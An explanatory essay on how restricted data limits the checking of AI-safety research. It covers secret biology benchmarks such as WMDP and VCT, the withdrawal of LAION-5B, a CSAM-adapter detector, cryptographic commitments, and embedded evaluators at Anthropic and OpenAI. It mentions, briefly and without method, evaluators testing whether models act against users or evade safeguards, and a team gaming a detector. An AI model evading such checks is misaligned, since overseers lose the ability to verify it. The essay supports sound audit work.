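Other researchers can check a result in three ways, and the restrictions on the data affect which are possible. They can rerun the study, applying the same code to the same data to see whether they get the same number. They can repeat it on new data to see whether the finding holds beyond the original sample. They can also audit how the team worked, including how it chose and labelled its data.

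| Restriction | Rerun | Repeat | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data is illegal to possess | Only a custodian can | Only another lawful holder can, though anyone can use benign proxies | Possible from code and logs |
| The test questions are secret | Only approved testers can | Anyone with the expertise can write new questions | Only if the auditor may read the questions |
| The owner has deleted the data | Nobody can | Possible if similar data still exists | Only from surviving records |
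| The company has not released the model | Only with the company's permission | Only on other models | Only if the company lets someone in |

A team that cannot share its data can still describe exactly how it made the dataset, so that someone else legally allowed to hold such data can build a similar one.

### Public questions and secret questions

The WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is an early attempt to publish a test on a dangerous subject. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity close to what an attacker would need. Li, Pan and colleagues removed questions they judged too sensitive to publish and released the remaining 3,668 in 2024. Anyone can download these, and researchers have used them widely to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

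Because the biology questions are public, outsiders could find flaws in them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that models could answer about a third of them correctly from the answer choices alone. A high score on those questions is weak evidence of what a model knows. The team published a smaller set that leaves those questions out.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder to inspect. The non-profit SecureBio and its partners introduced it in 2025 with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They published a few examples and shared the full set only with selected developers and researchers. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test.

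Keeping the questions secret stops people from using them as a guide to laboratory work and keeps them out of training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems, so a public test becomes less informative as copies spread. But testing a model on a company's servers sends the company the questions, so the test's owner has to trust the company not to keep them.

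Secrecy can also hide faulty questions. If 32 of the 322 answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. Readers would think it had gaps in its knowledge, and nobody without access to the questions could show otherwise. Human experts' low scores could mean that the questions are very hard, some of the keys are wrong, or both.

The owner of a secret test could reduce this doubt with little work by asking an independent expert to check a random sample of the questions. If the expert checked 60 questions and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 5%, because a test with errors in 5% of its questions would pass this check only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

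AI companies report results from secret tests in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks. They typically describe each test in a few sentences and compare the model's score with that of human experts. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 gives a score on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions in its published description, so readers cannot assume that the card's score and published VCT scores come from the same test.

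When a model is tested on nuclear weapons, even the score may be secret. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the National Nuclear Security Administration designs and runs the tests and shares only high-level results with the company. Anthropic does not publish those results, so readers know that the model was tested but not how it did.

Keeping the VCT's questions secret seems justified, because they concern real laboratory problems. Withholding the number of questions, the test version or the scoring method is harder to justify, since none of these would help an attacker. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a higher score means that the model improved or that the test changed.

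### When a dataset disappears

The withdrawal of LAION-5B caused a different problem, because researchers had already used it in their studies. LAION had promoted the dataset as making research on large models fully reproducible. Companies such as OpenAI did not disclose their training data, but anyone could train a model on LAION's list and compare the results.

For the eight months before the cleaned version came out, checking an earlier study required an old copy of the dataset, which LAION had urged people to delete or clean. The cleaned version let researchers train similar models again, but they still could not repeat the original experiment exactly.

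Suppose a 2022 study reported that a model trained on LAION-5B recognised 78% of a set of test pictures, and a new team using the cleaned list gets 76%. The difference might come from the removed entries, dead links, chance or a mistake in the original study. The new team can estimate the effect of chance by training the model several times, but it cannot tell the other explanations apart without the old data.

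A researcher who downloads a picture today can use LAION's stored hashes to check that it is the one LAION recorded in early 2023. But the hashes cannot recover a picture that has gone offline, and they do not prove what a laboratory downloaded in 2022, before LAION computed them.

The withdrawal also made the Stanford audit harder to check. In August 2024 LAION pointed out that no third party had checked Stanford's figure of 1,008 validated links since its publication. LAION reports that its own 2,236 matches include all 1,008. This is useful but not independent support, because LAION used hashes from Thiel and from the Canadian Centre, which had validated the links for Stanford.

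An owner that withdraws a dataset could give one complete copy to a custodian that is legally allowed to hold it. The custodian could then rerun old studies for others. This would have been easier for LAION-5B, which is a list of links, than for NudeNet, which consists of image files.

### What the MIT and Thorn team left out

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who developed Gaussian probing, deliberately withheld much of what a reader would need to check their main result. They did not disclose the names or locations of the 126 CSAM adapters, or how the adapters were obtained and verified. They wanted to avoid helping people find the adapters and to protect the operations of the organisations that held them.

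The first reason is a strong one for withholding names and locations, since an offender could use them to find a working tool. It is a weaker one for withholding details that would help others verify the result. The reported recall of 100% depends on the adapters being labelled correctly, which readers have to take on trust. The team could perhaps have stated how many people checked each label and how often they disagreed, without revealing anything about where the adapters came from.

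The researchers offer their tests on adult pornography as evidence that readers can examine. They name the image collections, describe how they varied the training, and explain the method in enough detail for another team to build it. But they planned to delete the datasets and the adapters trained on them upon publication, because the images might include intimate pictures of adults who had not consented. Other teams can therefore repeat the study by training new adapters, but they cannot rerun the tests on the original ones.

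A careful reader can still find inconsistencies in the paper itself. The team reports collecting 1,118 adapters from Civitai for one experiment, 493 ordinary and 525 pornographic, but those two counts add up to 1,018. A table of training settings includes at least 508 ordinary adapters and 547 pornographic ones, which matches neither count. These discrepancies may be writing errors, and they do not concern the CSAM adapters, but only someone with the original files could check.

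Withholding details also makes it harder for outsiders to look for weaknesses. The team asks anyone who finds a way to evade the detector to report it privately with a working demonstration. It promises to help fix the problem and encourages the finder to publish once every user has the fix. Most researchers could test the detector only with lawful adapters, so they might miss a weakness that matters only for CSAM.

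### Proving which data a team used

A custodian can prove that it did not change a secret dataset after seeing the results. To do this, it publishes a fingerprint of the dataset before the test, which cryptographers call a commitment:

1. The custodian joins a random string rᵢ to each item xᵢ and computes a cryptographic hash, hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ xᵢ), where ‖ means "joined to".
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left.
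3. It publishes that final hash on a dated public record.
4. After the test, an auditor who may lawfully see the items picks some at random. For each one, the custodian shows the item, its random string and the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one.

With 322 items, the auditor needs at most nine other hashes to check each one. If the custodian had changed even one character of an item, the final hash would not match. Without the random strings, someone could guess a question, or take a file they already had, and check whether its hash belonged to the set.

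A commitment also needs a stronger hash format, such as SHA-256, than the MD5 hashes the hotlines gave LAION. MD5 is an old format that works for recognising known files, but a dishonest custodian could prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash and swap them later.

A commitment shows only that the data stayed the same. The questions could still be faulty, and the custodian could have committed to several datasets and revealed only the one with the best result. Requiring custodians to list every commitment in a single public register would make this selective reporting easier to spot.

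Publishing a harmless parallel dataset lets outsiders run the code and look for mistakes. For an adapter detector, this could be a set of benign proxies like AISI's. To find out whether success on the proxies predicts success on CSAM, a custodian could test several detectors on both datasets and publish the scores. If the same detectors did best on both, outsiders would have some reason to trust the harmless set when they develop new detectors.

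### A custodian reruns the code

Suppose a university team reports that its detector catches 95% of CSAM adapters and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. A custodian holds the 200 CSAM adapters and 2,000 lawful adapters that the team used. The team sends its finished program, including the score above which it flags an adapter. The custodian checks that the program cannot send data out and runs it on an isolated computer.

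The program flags 190 of the 200 CSAM adapters and 20 of the 2,000 lawful ones, which matches the paper. The custodian signs a statement with these totals, the date, a hash of the program and the commitment to the dataset. Readers now know that the team did not invent its scores or add them up incorrectly. The check would not detect several other problems.

The rerun would not reveal wrong labels, because it uses the same labels. Suppose 20 of the 200 adapters labeled "CSAM" are really lawful pornography, and the program flagged all 20. It then caught 170 of 180 harmful adapters, or 94%, which is close to the certified figure. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 2,020 lawful adapters, or 2%, which is twice the certified rate.

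A rerun would not reveal that a program relies on a shortcut. If the program had learnt to recognise the software offenders used for training, it would get the same excellent score again. This is also a risk in the Gaussian probing study.

The team may have tried many versions and submitted the one that scored highest. If 20 versions each had a true recall of 90% and made independent mistakes, the highest score on 200 adapters would average about 94% by luck alone.

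A dishonest team that had obtained the files' hashes could write a program that uses them to look up the answers. A custodian that reads the code might notice a list of hashes, but would be much less likely to notice that a trained classifier had memorised the files.

The custodian can deal with most of these problems by also running the program on adapters that it receives after the team submits its code. The team could not have memorised these adapters or chosen a version of the program that happened to suit them. A shortcut would also fail if the new adapters came from different sources. Labels need a separate check, in which a second assessor grades a sample without seeing the first assessor's grades.

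The custodian should also have no stake in the result. Three of the researchers behind Gaussian probing work at Thorn, and Suriyakumar and colleagues expect that organisations may deploy the method in partnership with Thorn. A rerun by another organisation would therefore be more convincing than one by Thorn.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some results depend on evidence that only an AI company has, such as an unreleased model or its training records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

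In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and can ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful once the company has replaced that model. Anthropic has no veto, so it cannot block a METR report, but this would not by itself rule out a delay.

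Two of OpenAI's assessors have described their terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The complete report, including anything withheld from the public, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management.

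*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
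|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A separate scope for each assessor |
| Limits on publishing | No company veto | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential information |
| Delay | No veto, so no indefinite block | OpenAI can request one |
| Openness about redactions | METR can say whether they affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can say the same |

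Anthropic could not block METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but according to METR, it redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

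Some redactions matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where the report said so. Evidence about the speed of a company's research is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about whether its models misbehave.

An evaluator can also disagree with the company in public. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That case would have been much harder to make from the public version alone.

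The OpenAI programme has had a more difficult start. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In early December Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment, which was meant to put six people inside the company for four months. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the narrower scope could leave Apollo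 unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

The public knows about this dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Without such rights, an evaluator who saw very little could publish a reassuring report, and readers would not know how little evidence it was based on.

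Giving an evaluator inside access does not replace tests that others can run. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about METR's work at Anthropic. For example, an embedded evaluator could publish a test for the released model so that outsiders could at least check whether the model behaves as the report describes.

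Embedded evaluators could also audit a company's CSAM tests, although working inside the company would give them no legal right to open illegal images. They could read the test log, count the attempts and refusals, and check the published failure rate against those counts. They would still need a custodian to confirm that the company had labelled the images correctly.
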